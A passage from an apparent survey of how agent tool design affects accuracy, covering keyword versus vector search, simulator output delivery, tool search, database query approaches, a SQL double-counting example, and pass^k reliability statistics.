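With inline results, keyword search scored higher in all ten rows, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. The harness mattered about as much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 percent with keyword search in Chronos but 76.7 percent in Claude Code. Part of that gap may exist because Chronos gives the model different instructions for each type of question and starts every run with 15 results from a vector search. Even its "keyword only" agents therefore had some help from embeddings.

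The paper's second experiment casts doubt on keyword search's consistent lead over vector search. Sen and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant conversation, and one setting again used the complete histories with inline results. In that setting, Claude Opus 4.6 with keyword search in Claude Code scored 94.0 percent, up from 76.7 in the first experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.9, up from 55.2. Vector search scored higher in five of the nine combinations that had scores for both methods. Sen and colleagues don't explain why the two experiments differ, and the difference is too large to be chance alone with 116 questions.

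Irrelevant text did little harm to either method in the same experiment. When the number of chat sessions increased from five to the full 39 to 66, the average score fell by about 1 point for keyword search and 2.5 for vector search.

Keyword search seems able to compete with vector search when an agent can rephrase its queries and the answer is a literal fact. Sen and colleagues claim no more than this, and they note that the result may differ where the evidence is rarely literal, as when an agent has to combine findings from scientific abstracts.

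### Why results in files can cost accuracy

Saving search results to a file lowered the average for keyword search by 11 points and left the average for vector search almost unchanged. GPT-5.4 in Codex dropped the most, from 93.1 to 55.2 percent. Sen and colleagues suspect that some agents have trouble opening the file and using what they find, but they did not analyze individual runs to test this.

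Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found one cause in a setting where they could check every step. They gave agents PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry, and multiple-choice questions about quantities such as the acidity of a solution after a reaction. The wrong options often differ from the right one only in the last digit. Zhang and colleagues reran all 200 questions of an existing benchmark and discarded 42 with faulty answers or wording, leaving 158.

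PHREEQC writes reports of up to 846,800 characters. In the inline condition, the harness pasted the report into the conversation and cut out the middle if the report exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other condition, the agent received a table of contents with line numbers and could choose which sections to read. Averaged over all runs, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points lower with the table of contents than with the inline report, and GPT-5.2 scored 7.9 points lower. The scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than 1 point. Only GPT-5.1's drop was statistically significant in this comparison.

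To find where the losses arose, Zhang and colleagues reran all 11,007 simulations that the agents had set up. PHREEQC gives the same output every time, so they could answer three questions about each run without a human or model judge:

- *Build*: did any of the agent's simulations produce the right value?
- *Exposure*: if so, did that value reach the agent?
- *Closure*: if the agent saw it, did it choose the matching answer?

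The stage columns below cover the 137 questions with numerical answers, and the last column covers all 158. All figures are percentages from the runs with complete logs. In the rows marked "with instruction", the harness also gave the agent an instruction to take its answer from the simulator's report.

| Model | Delivery | Build | Exposure | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Inline | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 65.8 |
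| | Contents | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 55.5 |
| | Contents, with instruction | 50.7 | 92.1 | 99.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Inline | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 67.7 |
| | Contents | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 58.0 |
| | Contents, with instruction | 63.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Inline | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 76.6 |
| | Contents | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 73.4 |
| | Contents, with instruction | 78.5 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
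| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Contents | 86.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 90.3 |

Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives the share of questions that an agent answered correctly after seeing the right value. For GPT-5.2, this is about 60 percent inline and 47 percent with the table of contents. The rest of its correct answers were lucky guesses. GPT-5.2 set up its simulations almost equally well in both conditions, so it lost accuracy mainly by misusing values it had computed.

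With a table of contents, the GPT models often didn't open the report. GPT-5.2 skipped it in 60 percent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53 percent and GPT-5.4 in 42 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only about 10 percent. The GPT models usually read a second file instead, which they had the simulator write and which gives the same values with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the last digits and chose 2.750. When such a mistake was possible, GPT-5.2 made it in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

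An instruction to round correctly didn't help. GPT-5.2 still skipped the report in 55 percent of runs and cut off digits in 17 of 25 cases. Naming the report as the source to use almost eliminated the skipping and raised closure to about 99 percent. Pasting in every report that fits, and using a table of contents only for longer ones, worked nearly as well and required no knowledge of the simulator.

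Zhang and colleagues also froze GPT-5.2's runs right after the first successful simulation and continued each one both ways. The table of contents still lowered the score by 9.4 points, so differences in the simulations can't explain the loss. The size of the loss depends on the questions, though. When the answer options differ by one digit, a cut-off digit makes an answer wrong, but an engineer who needs the pH to one decimal place wouldn't notice it. The GPT agents also ran at default settings with no request for extra reasoning, so current models in normal use may do better.

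The table of contents reduced input tokens by only 6 percent for GPT-5.2 and 13 percent for the other two GPT models. On these questions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 lost a lot of accuracy while saving little money. Agents that write programs also risk losing accuracy whenever they read a summary they printed themselves instead of the original record.

### Searching for functions

Agents can search for functions as well as documents. In Anthropic's tool search, the developer marks most functions as deferred, so the model starts with only a search tool and a few functions it uses often. The model searches by keyword or text pattern, and the harness adds the full descriptions of the matching functions to the conversation. The beginning of the prompt stays the same, so caching still works.

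In Anthropic's example, describing more than 50 functions takes about 72,000 tokens, while the search tool and the three to five functions it finds take about 3,500. With the search tool, accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large function libraries rose from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it used. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that better models handle long function lists better, though two models are weak evidence. Rai's results are consistent with this, because a short list substantially improved direct calls only for the weakest model.

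Searching works well on libraries of moderate size. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), vector search over 121 MCP functions put the right one among the top three results 97.1 percent of the time. Searching gets harder with thousands of functions, many of them similar. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested several methods with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Prepared retrieval had an F1 score of 0.50 with 4,000 functions and 0.42 with 8,000. Search-R1, a method that trains a model to steer its own search, scored 0.70 and 0.64. Training the prepared version raised its scores only to 0.55 and 0.44. Steering the search therefore seems to help even a small model choose among thousands of functions, if it has been trained to do so.

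The search tool also matters, as the poor results of Patel and colleagues' file-searching agents showed. Anthropic recommends giving each function a clear name and description, because its search matches only against those. It also says a search step isn't worth the delay when there are fewer than about ten functions.

### Documentation for agents that write code

Retrieval can also give an agent the information it needs to write code. The agent in *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) does materials science by writing Python that calls existing scientific libraries. A wrong function name or parameter stops such a program, so the agent can search the libraries' source code and documentation before it writes.

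Zhang and Yakobson tested this on 300 multiple-choice questions about pymatgen, a popular library for analyzing materials.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.3% | 87.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.3% | 96.7% | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.0% | 96.3% | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 98.0% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 90.0% | 98.7% | 8.7 |

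Newer models were more accurate about the library without retrieval, but retrieval still removed most of their errors. It helped most with little-used software. On jobflow-remote, a library for running jobs on remote computers, it raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's score from 76.3 to 97.3 percent. Training data contains little about such a library, and presumably even less about a company's internal functions.

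The choice of search method made little difference here. On 500 questions about the manual of a physics program, Gemini 3.0 Flash got 498 right with keyword search and 495 with embeddings, even though the embeddings ranked the right passages much higher. A model that reads several results can probably find the answer even when the right passage is ranked low. Splitting source code at function boundaries, and keeping the class name and imports with each piece, scored 97.0 percent on pymatgen, compared with 94 to 96 percent for fixed-length pieces.

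These gains may overstate the benefit in practice. Language models wrote the questions from the same library code and documentation that the agent searched. Also, an agent that runs its code often gets an error message when it uses a wrong name, so it can correct some mistakes without documentation, as the agent in Zhang and Yakobson's trials repeatedly did.

Documentation didn't prevent errors of scientific judgment. In one trial, the agent had to train a model of the forces between atoms in a crystal. It chose simulations lasting one picosecond, although the copper atoms need at least ten to make the jump being studied. The code ran, and the model passed its accuracy test because the test data came from equally short simulations. The agent succeeded on its second attempt, after the researchers gave it a published paper to read and required simulations of at least 20 picoseconds.

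Such an agent therefore uses search to find out how a function works or what experts usually do, and then runs a program to do the calculation. Rai's hand-written hints helped code agents in a similar way to search.

### Code that filters search results

Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (February 2026) describes a version of web search in which Claude writes code to filter the results before they enter the context window. Anthropic tested it on models with no other tools, using BrowseComp, whose questions each have one answer that is hard to find online, and DeepSearchQA, whose questions mostly require a complete list of answers.

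| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary search | With code filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

Anthropic summarizes this as an average improvement of 11 percent, meaning percentage points, with 24 percent fewer input tokens. Anthropic also weighted the tokens by price and found that the cost fell for Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks but rose for Opus 4.6. Writing filters adds output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

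These gains are much larger than those Du and colleagues found on web searches, where code barely helped their 8-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's models are far stronger and may be better at writing a filter that removes menus and advertisements but keeps the relevant paragraph. But Anthropic compared code filtering only with no filtering. A filter prepared by the developer, such as a reranker that picks the best passages from each page, might achieve part of the gain without letting the model choose what to keep.

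Anthropic has since made code the standard way for models to search in its search benchmarks. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) describes the setup for Claude Sonnet 5, in which the model can search the web and fetch pages only from programs. One question can require more than 50 page fetches.

Developers still have to make some choices for such an agent. When a conversation in Li's setup reaches 200,000 tokens, a separate model call replaces the history with a summary. By default, the summary may omit the original question, and the agent then often asks the user to repeat it, which scores zero. Li avoids this by instructing the model to begin every summary with the question, word for word.

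## Questions put to databases: ready-made queries against queries the model writes

A model can get figures from a database by calling functions a developer prepared or by writing its own queries. Most studies compare only two arrangements, but one from autumn 2026 tested search, fixed calls and code on the same data with the same model.

### Three arrangements on the same data

*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses three *knowledge graphs*, databases that store things and the named relations between them. Amazon covers products, MAG covers research papers and their authors, and Prime covers biomedicine. A typical question asks for papers on data quality by researchers at the University of the Balearic Islands. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-6-Luna in the same harness with the same time limit, but differed in what they could use. The table shows the percentage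 of 710 questions for which each agent's top-ranked answer was correct.

| What the agent could use | Amazon | MAG | Prime | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search and record lookup | 58.5 | 48.5 | 40.7 | 47.7 |
| The same, plus a function that lists a record's neighbors | 59.8 | 87.6 | 66.4 | 72.8 |
| Those same functions, called from Python | 60.4 | 90.2 | 67.1 | 74.2 |
| All the data as files, with a shell and Python | 59.1 | 91.0 | 69.6 | 75.2 |
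| All the data as files, with a shell and a single Python run | 48.2 | 87.2 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| All the data as files, with a shell but no Python | 48.8 | 86.1 | 62.9 | 68.3 |
| Files without the relations, with a shell and Python | 49.4 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 44.2 |

Search scored 25 points below fixed calls, but the search agent also couldn't follow relations, such as the link from an author to her papers. In the last row, which separates the two effects, an agent with free code but no relations scored 44.2 percent, slightly below search. Access to the relations therefore added 25 to 31 points, while extra freedom over the same data added very little. On the Amazon questions, which depend mostly on the text of product pages, search did about as well as the other methods.

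With the relations available, free code scored 2.4 points higher than fixed calls, a difference of 17 questions out of 710. It beat the same functions called from Python by only seven questions. Each variant ran once, so either gap could be due to chance. When Bai and colleagues moved the free-code agent to another harness, Codex, its score dropped to 73.0 percent, which erased nearly all of its lead over fixed calls. The ready-made functions did slightly better than free code on the share of all correct answers that appear in the top 20 (79.5 percent against 78.0). Changing the model made a much larger difference. On the full set of 7,108 questions, free code scored 71.5 percent with GPT-6-Luna and 82.1 percent with GPT-6-Astra.

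Free code did have a clear advantage on questions that involve many records. The neighbor function returns at most 20 results, and the university in the example has 66 researchers in the database. The agent with fixed calls never came across the right paper. The free-code agent collected all 236 papers by the 66 researchers, intersected them with the 86 papers on data quality, and ranked the right one first. On the 100 questions where both function-calling agents listed neighbors at least ten times, free code led fixed calls by 9 points and programmatic calls by 6. On the other 610 questions, it led by 1.3 and 0.2 points. Calling the function from Python doesn't remove the limit of 20, but a developer could remove it by letting the function return further pages of results.

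The experiment also tests the prediction that several short programs work better than one long one. Limiting the agent to a single Python run lowered its score by 6.2 points, leaving it less than a point above the agent with no Python. Agents with unlimited runs wrote about four programs per question and often reused record numbers that an earlier program had printed.

A shell without Python did worse than the fixed functions, even though it gave access to all the data. The agent often printed entire records, and an Amazon record includes every customer review. The developer had limited the neighbor and search functions to returning only names, types and numbers.

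Bai and colleagues didn't test questions that ask for totals or agents that write in a database query language such as SQL, and both matter for ordinary business databases.

### Access to the data

A test of financial questions found a much larger gap, which access also explains. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked 14 agent configurations for 500 specific figures, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. Some agents had only web search, while others also had three functions that find a company, list the data available for it and return the values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

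| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 23.0 | not tested | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| Web search, with reasoning | 19.8 | not tested | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| Web search plus data functions | 88.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 86.6 |
| Web search plus data functions, with reasoning | 90.8 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5's 71-point gain with reasoning is almost no evidence about the effect of giving a model more freedom over its tools, because both versions choose functions and fill in arguments, and neither writes code. The data functions also read the same database that Kim and Huang took the questions and correct answers from. Both researchers work for Daloopa, which sells the data.

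The 71-point gap is too high for most agents, even as a measure of access. With web search alone, Claude stopped without answering on 55 percent of the questions, often after finding relevant information, and Kim and Huang attribute about 35 points of the gap to this. That leaves 36 points, compared with total gaps of 18 for GPT-5.2 and 21 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's search tool returned only short excerpts, while the other two could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files, which probably explains much of the remaining difference. Roughly 20 points is a better estimate of what the data functions add for an agent that can already read full pages and PDF tables. Anthropic's newer search setup lets its models fetch pages, so Claude's figure is probably out of date.

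Ready-made functions also nearly erased the differences in score between AI developers' models. With reasoning switched on, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored between 89 and 91 percent. Some of the remaining errors involved fiscal years, which companies name differently. A year that ends in March 2025 may be fiscal 2024 at one company and fiscal 2025 at another, and a function will accept either.

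### Patient records

Tests on hospital records show where code helps after an agent already has the data. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,931 questions about individual patients. The records follow FHIR, a standard that stores each measurement, prescription or hospital stay as a separate item with links to others. The average patient has about 9,000 items. The results below are for OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025.

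| Arrangement | Needed items found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes one query | 43% | 25% |
| Ready-made functions, one turn | 58% | 22% |
| Ready-made functions plus Python, one turn | 58% | 33% |
| Ready-made functions, several turns | 71% | 20% |
| Ready-made functions plus Python, several turns | 68% | 50% |

Over several turns, Python raised the share of correct answers from 20 to 50 percent without finding more of the needed items. The three other models gained 24 to 30 points in the same way. The ready-made functions return every item of a given type for a patient, and models have difficulty reading that much nested text. Lee and colleagues also limited every model to 32,000 tokens of context, which probably made code look more valuable than it would with a modern context window. However, a full patient record averages about 3 million tokens, too many for any ordinary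 window.

Queries the model wrote were often too narrow. One question asked when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. The agent searched for respiratory rate under its international code, 9279-1, but this hospital's data uses 220210. The database correctly returned nothing, and the agent reported that no such measurement existed, although the right answer was 2 a.m.

An empty result isn't enough to reveal this mistake, because about 24 percent of the questions have an empty answer. These questions also favor the agent that wrote its own query, which got 41 percent of them right, against 23 percent for the agent with ready-made functions in one turn. That difference adds about 4.4 points to its overall score, more than its lead of 3.4 points, so the ready-made functions did slightly better on the other questions. Lee and colleagues didn't test model-written queries over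 several turns, which would have given the agent a chance to notice the wrong code and try again.

### Choosing the steps and writing the SQL

*ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026), a study at the drug company Bayer, compared a scripted pipeline with agents that choose their own steps. The pipeline writes a SQL query, fills in the medical codes, runs the query and puts the result into words, always in that order and without revision. The agents can inspect tables, run test queries and correct their SQL before answering.

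Ziletti and colleagues asked 156 questions of a database in the supplier's own format and 153 of one in a standard format called OMOP. Each question can lead to a mistake that epidemiologists know well. For example, one asks for the number of new gout cases in a year, and a poorly written query would also count people who already had gout. An answer passes if its method avoids the mistake.

The pipeline passed 50 percent of the questions on the supplier's format and 49 percent on OMOP. Ten agent configurations with Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an average of 26.7 points higher on the supplier's format (95 percent confidence interval 18.7 to 35.0) and 20.4 points higher on OMOP (13.3 to 27.5). Agents with the weaker open model gpt-oss-120b showed no clear gain on either. They made little use of their freedom, averaging about four tool calls per question compared with the pipeline's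 three.

In another test, Ziletti and colleagues removed the specialized tools that turn a question into SQL, so Claude Sonnet 5 had to write all the SQL itself. For the "critique" rows, they prompted the agent to question its own interpretation and study design.

| Database and prompt | Accuracy, with and without the tools | Tool calls, with and without | Seconds, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
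| Supplier's format, plain | 75%, 76% | 9.4, 16.8 | 565, 197 |
| Supplier's format, critique | 83%, 81% | 14.6, 22.0 | 631, 329 |
| OMOP, plain | 75%, 84% | 8.8, 18.6 | 275, 177 |
| OMOP, critique | 82%, 84% | 12.0, 22.8 | 355, 290 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, apart from a 9-point rise on OMOP with the plain prompt. The agents made 1.5 to 2.1 times as many tool calls but finished sooner, probably because each specialized tool calls another language model to write the SQL, which takes longer than running a simple query.

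The agents and the pipeline can both run any SQL, but only the agents can look at a result and revise their next step, so comparing them tests the effect of control over the order of steps. Removing the specialized tools keeps that control but means the model must write all the SQL itself. For a strong model, being able to look at results and revise added more than 20 points, while help with writing the query made no measurable difference. Neither test covers an agent limited to ready-made queries, because Ascent's agents could always run SQL directly.

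The comparison with the pipeline has some weaknesses. The agents used an additional model and about twice as much time, so part of their gain may come from extra computation. Two language models graded the answers, and a third decided the 13 to 18 percent on which they disagreed. The judges also read each system's reasoning, which may favor an agent that explains its choices well. An answer that avoids the trap may still contain another error, so the true share of correct answers is probably lower for both the agents and the pipeline.

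### A query that runs and is wrong

Bayer's staff worried most about queries that ran but contained errors. Some counted individual billing records when the question was about hospital stays, and the results looked reasonable. The same mistake is easy to make with the travel expenses from the first section.

Suppose the company wants each person's third-quarter travel spending, counting only expenses that have a receipt. The receipts are in a separate table, so a model might write this:

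```sql
SELECT p.name, SUM(x.amount) AS spent
FROM staff p
JOIN expenses x ON x.staff_id = p.id
JOIN receipts r ON r.expense_id = x.id
WHERE x.quarter = 'Q3' AND x.category = 'travel'
GROUP BY p.id, p.name;
```

The join produces a row for every pair of an expense and a receipt. Take an employee with three expenses.

| Expense | Amount | Receipts | Rows after the join | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
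| Flight | $1,800 | 2 | 2 | $3,600 |
| Hotel | $900 | 1 | 1 | $900 |
| Taxi | $18 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

She has two receipts for the flight, a booking confirmation and a card slip, so the query counts the flight twice. It returns $4,500 instead of the correct total of $2,700. If her limit is $4,000, the company will wrongly conclude that she overspent. The database raises no error because the query is valid, and $4,500 is a believable amount.

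The model could fix the query by removing the join to `receipts` and adding a condition that only asks whether a receipt exists:

```sql
AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM receipts r
            WHERE r.expense_id = x.id)
```

Printing the number of rows next to the number of different expenses is a better safeguard than using `SUM(DISTINCT x.amount)`, which gives the right answer here but fails when someone has two separate hotel bills of $900. For this employee, the faulty query adds up three rows for only two expenses, which shows that one expense was counted twice.

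A developer can make the same mistake in a ready-made function, and then everyone who uses it gets wrong totals. But the developer can check the function once against a known total and keep using it, whereas a model that writes a new query for each question can make a new mistake each time.

Running successfully is therefore a poor measure of whether a query or call is correct. In *RAG Strategies for Natural Language-Based SQL Query and REST API Call Generation* (Schlippe, Martin and Marketsmüller, 2026), GPT-5 wrote calls to a simulated banking system. Without documentation, 28 percent of its calls ran successfully, but none of them went to the right function. With a search over the documentation, up to 79 percent ran, and about 4 percent matched the reference call exactly. A slightly different call may also be valid, but the calls used the right function only about half the time at best.

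The way the system searched the documentation also affected how many calls ran. When the collection held only documents about these calls, letting the model search repeatedly gave the highest share of calls that ran, 79 percent. After Schlippe and colleagues mixed in descriptions of database tables, that share fell to 51 percent, while the share for a single search with the user's own words rose slightly to 76 percent. More control over the search apparently gave the model more chances to pick up the wrong kind of document.

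### Large programs and small steps

Company data is often spread over several databases that are hard to combine. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, built the Data Agent Benchmark to imitate this. It has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and every question needs at least two databases. The same book may have the ID `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in another, and a publication date may appear only inside a sentence. The agents could write any queries or Python, and each tried every question five times.

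| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Total cost | Model calls per attempt | Database queries | Other Python runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | $705 | 30.5 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | $484 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | $294 | 23.4 | 10.1 | 13.8 |

GPT-5.5 also had the best pass@5, giving at least one correct answer in five attempts on 70 percent of the questions. A user who asks each question once gets a correct answer 57 percent of the time, and if she asks five times and gets different answers, she has no way to tell which one is correct.

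Ma and colleagues conclude that large programs are more cost-efficient than step-by-step exploration. GPT-5.5 typically inspected the tables, ran the queries and combined the results in one large program, while Claude split the same work into many small commands. On one question about software vulnerabilities, Claude used five Python runs to explore a database that GPT-5.5 explored in one. Claude cost about $1.36 per attempt and GPT-5.5 about $0.93.

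The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the agents differ in model, price and harness as well as in style. Gemini ran even more small Python programs than Claude and was the cheapest of the three, at about $0.57 per attempt. Bai and colleagues changed only the number of programs and found that using a single program was much less accurate. The two results are compatible if an agent should combine routine steps but still look at the results in between. GPT-5.5 averaged 16 model calls per attempt, so it did look at intermediate results.

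Separate databases can answer requests simultaneously, so all three agents could easily have saved time by sending several together. They did so on fewer than 10 percent of their turns.

Among attempts that finished with a wrong answer, GPT-5, acting as judge, attributed 57 percent to faulty code or queries, 31 percent to a wrong plan and 11 percent to the wrong data. These figures are rough, since a researcher who checked 30 of the labels fully agreed with 20, but a judge based on GPT-5.4 also attributed most of the failures to plans and code.

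In one typical faulty plan, the agent averages the ratings for each book and then averages those results, instead of averaging all the reviews together. Suppose a decade has two books, one with a single five-star review and the other with 99 three-star reviews. The average of the two books' ratings is 4.0, but the average of the 100 reviews is 3.02. Faulty code often involved text patterns. One pattern meant to find "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", and another extracted part of a book's ISBN as its year of publication. No agent solved any of the patent questions, where dates take forms such as "March the 18th, 2019". The agents kept writing patterns for such text and almost never had a language model read it.

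Removing hints about what was wrong with the data changed the agents' accuracy by at most 4 points, and two of the three agents did slightly better without them. A hint covers a whole dataset, so an agent may act on it where it doesn't apply. In one case, an agent replaced a correct answer because of a hint about damaged identifiers that didn't affect the question. On government spending data, though, agents without hints never discovered the damaged identifiers. They made fewer queries and returned wrong answers, so a run with few queries can be a sign that the agent has missed something.

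### Results by type of question

The value of database functions depends a lot on what the user asks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESL-Bench*, created 100 artificial patients with years of daily measurements, medical exams and life events, and wrote 100 questions about each. GPT-5.4 answered them with three kinds of access to the data: general tools to look up, query, read and search it; functions that filter, join and total database tables; and HippoRAG, a retrieval system that links related passages in a graph. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the version of each with the highest total accuracy.

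| Type of question | General tools | Database functions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 52.3 | 73.8 | 67.7 |
| Trends over time | 76.5 | 70.0 | 38.0 |
| Comparisons | 32.0 | 67.0 | 18.1 |
| Abnormal values | 75.7 | 66.1 | 35.7 |
| Explaining a change | 17.9 | 26.4 | 17.9 |
| All | 49.2 | 57.9 | 37.7 |

Retrieval was quite good at looking up single values, which usually appear in one passage. It fell furthest behind the database functions on comparisons, such as which events affected the same measurement as a high-salt diet, because the evidence is scattered over many passages. Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 50 raised the score on comparisons from 8 to 18 percent but left the overall score almost unchanged. The same difficulty makes retrieval unsuitable for the travel question.

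All three kinds of access scored between 69 and 76 percent on easy questions. On hard ones, database functions scored 51 percent, general tools 36 and retrieval 30. A trial with only easy questions would miss most of this difference.

Database functions weren't always better than general tools, and their results depended on the prompt. When Li and colleagues tried three prompts with increasing medical detail, the total score fell from 57.9 to 56.4 and then 47.6 percent. The most detailed prompt was best for looking up values but halved the score on trends. Gemini 3 Flash with the general tools scored 62.9 percent, higher than any database agent, so a different model could outweigh the difference in tools. The database agents also appear to be the researchers' own product, and the artificial records are tidier than a hospital's.

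These database functions sit between fixed calls and free SQL. The developer wrote the filter, join and total operations, but the model decides how to combine them. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a move to a more restrictive version of this design, in an agent that analyzes A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. The model originally wrote Python for everything. It now mostly uses commands with fixed arguments, which check each request before running it, but it can still write Python for unusual analyses. The commands reject requests for results from before the experiment began. A free query might have returned an empty table, which the model could mistake for a finding.

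## Repeated runs: whether more freedom makes an agent less predictable

A command that rejects impossible dates limits what an agent can do, but the agent may still run a different analysis each time someone asks the same question. People who call an agent predictable can mean that it succeeds every time, that it takes the same steps every time, or that they know beforehand the worst it could do. An agent can have any of these qualities without the others. It may answer the travel question correctly every quarter but look up the employees in a different order each time. It may run the same query every time and always count the same flight twice. Or its steps and the accuracy of its answers may both vary, but it can't pay anyone by mistake because it has only read access to the expense records.

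### Success every time

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual estimate of pass@k for programs that unit tests can check. One success is enough there, because the tests show which program works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer and nobody checks it against a known answer.

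If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Take 8 successes in 10 runs, with k = 5. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain no failure, so pass^5 is 56/252, or about 0.22. The estimate of pass@5 is 1, because any five runs include at least three successes.

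Raising 0.8 to the fifth power is simpler and gives 0.33, which is correct if the agent's true success rate is known to be 0.8. But ten runs measure that rate only roughly, and taking a power exaggerates upward errors more than downward ones. If the true rate is 0.8, the simple method averages about 0.41 over many ten-run experiments, while the formula above averages 0.33. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains this bias. The formula is still imprecise for a single task, since nine successes in ten would give 0.50 and ten would give 1.

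Researchers compute pass^k for each task and then average over the tasks. The order matters because two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 8 of 10 runs on every task | 10 of 10 on eight tasks, none on the other two |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 100% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 22% | 80% |

Agent A is the better choice if someone can recognise a right answer and discard the rest. Otherwise Agent B is easier to work with, because a company can find out which two tasks it fails and give them to a person.

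Agents limited to fixed calls can be very inconsistent too. With function calls, GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was only about 25 percent. If it had a 61 percent chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent, so it must have solved some tasks quite reliably.

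Newer models differ widely in how consistently they succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. The agents had 27 to 38 functions to use, depending on the type of business. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 47.5 percent of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7 percent of single attempts. It solved 89.4 percent of tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent every time, so it resembles Agent A much more than Claude Opus 5 does. Part of the variation in both benchmarks may come from the simulated customer, a language model that can word its replies differently in each run.

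The drop is similar in data analysis. According to *IDA-Bench* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 reached the required result on 25 percent of tasks in one attempt, but on only 5 percent in all three attempts. Such drops are easy to miss because many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out.

More runs don't make up for having few tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

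(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single run on a given task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In their simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 0.025 and made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

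Training can also change an agent's consistency, even when its tools stay the same. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on the business tasks. Average success rose by 4 to 15 points across the five types of business, but pass@20 hardly changed. Training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

### Six sets of tools for the same repairs

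*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, August 2026), from Purdue University and Microsoft Research, is the most direct test of how tools affect consistency. The researchers had three models repair 65 faults in existing software, using six sets of tools. Each model attempted each repair ten times with each set, for a total of 11,700 runs. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each repair worked.

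All six sets gave the agent similar abilities. The baseline had only a command shell. Another set kept the shell and added four small functions for searching files, viewing part of a file, replacing text and creating a file. The search set added a function that takes a request in plain English, which a second copy of the model carries out with ordinary shell commands. Two sets added a place to write notes or to list hypotheses about the fault. The last had no shell tool, and the agent wrote all its actions in Python.

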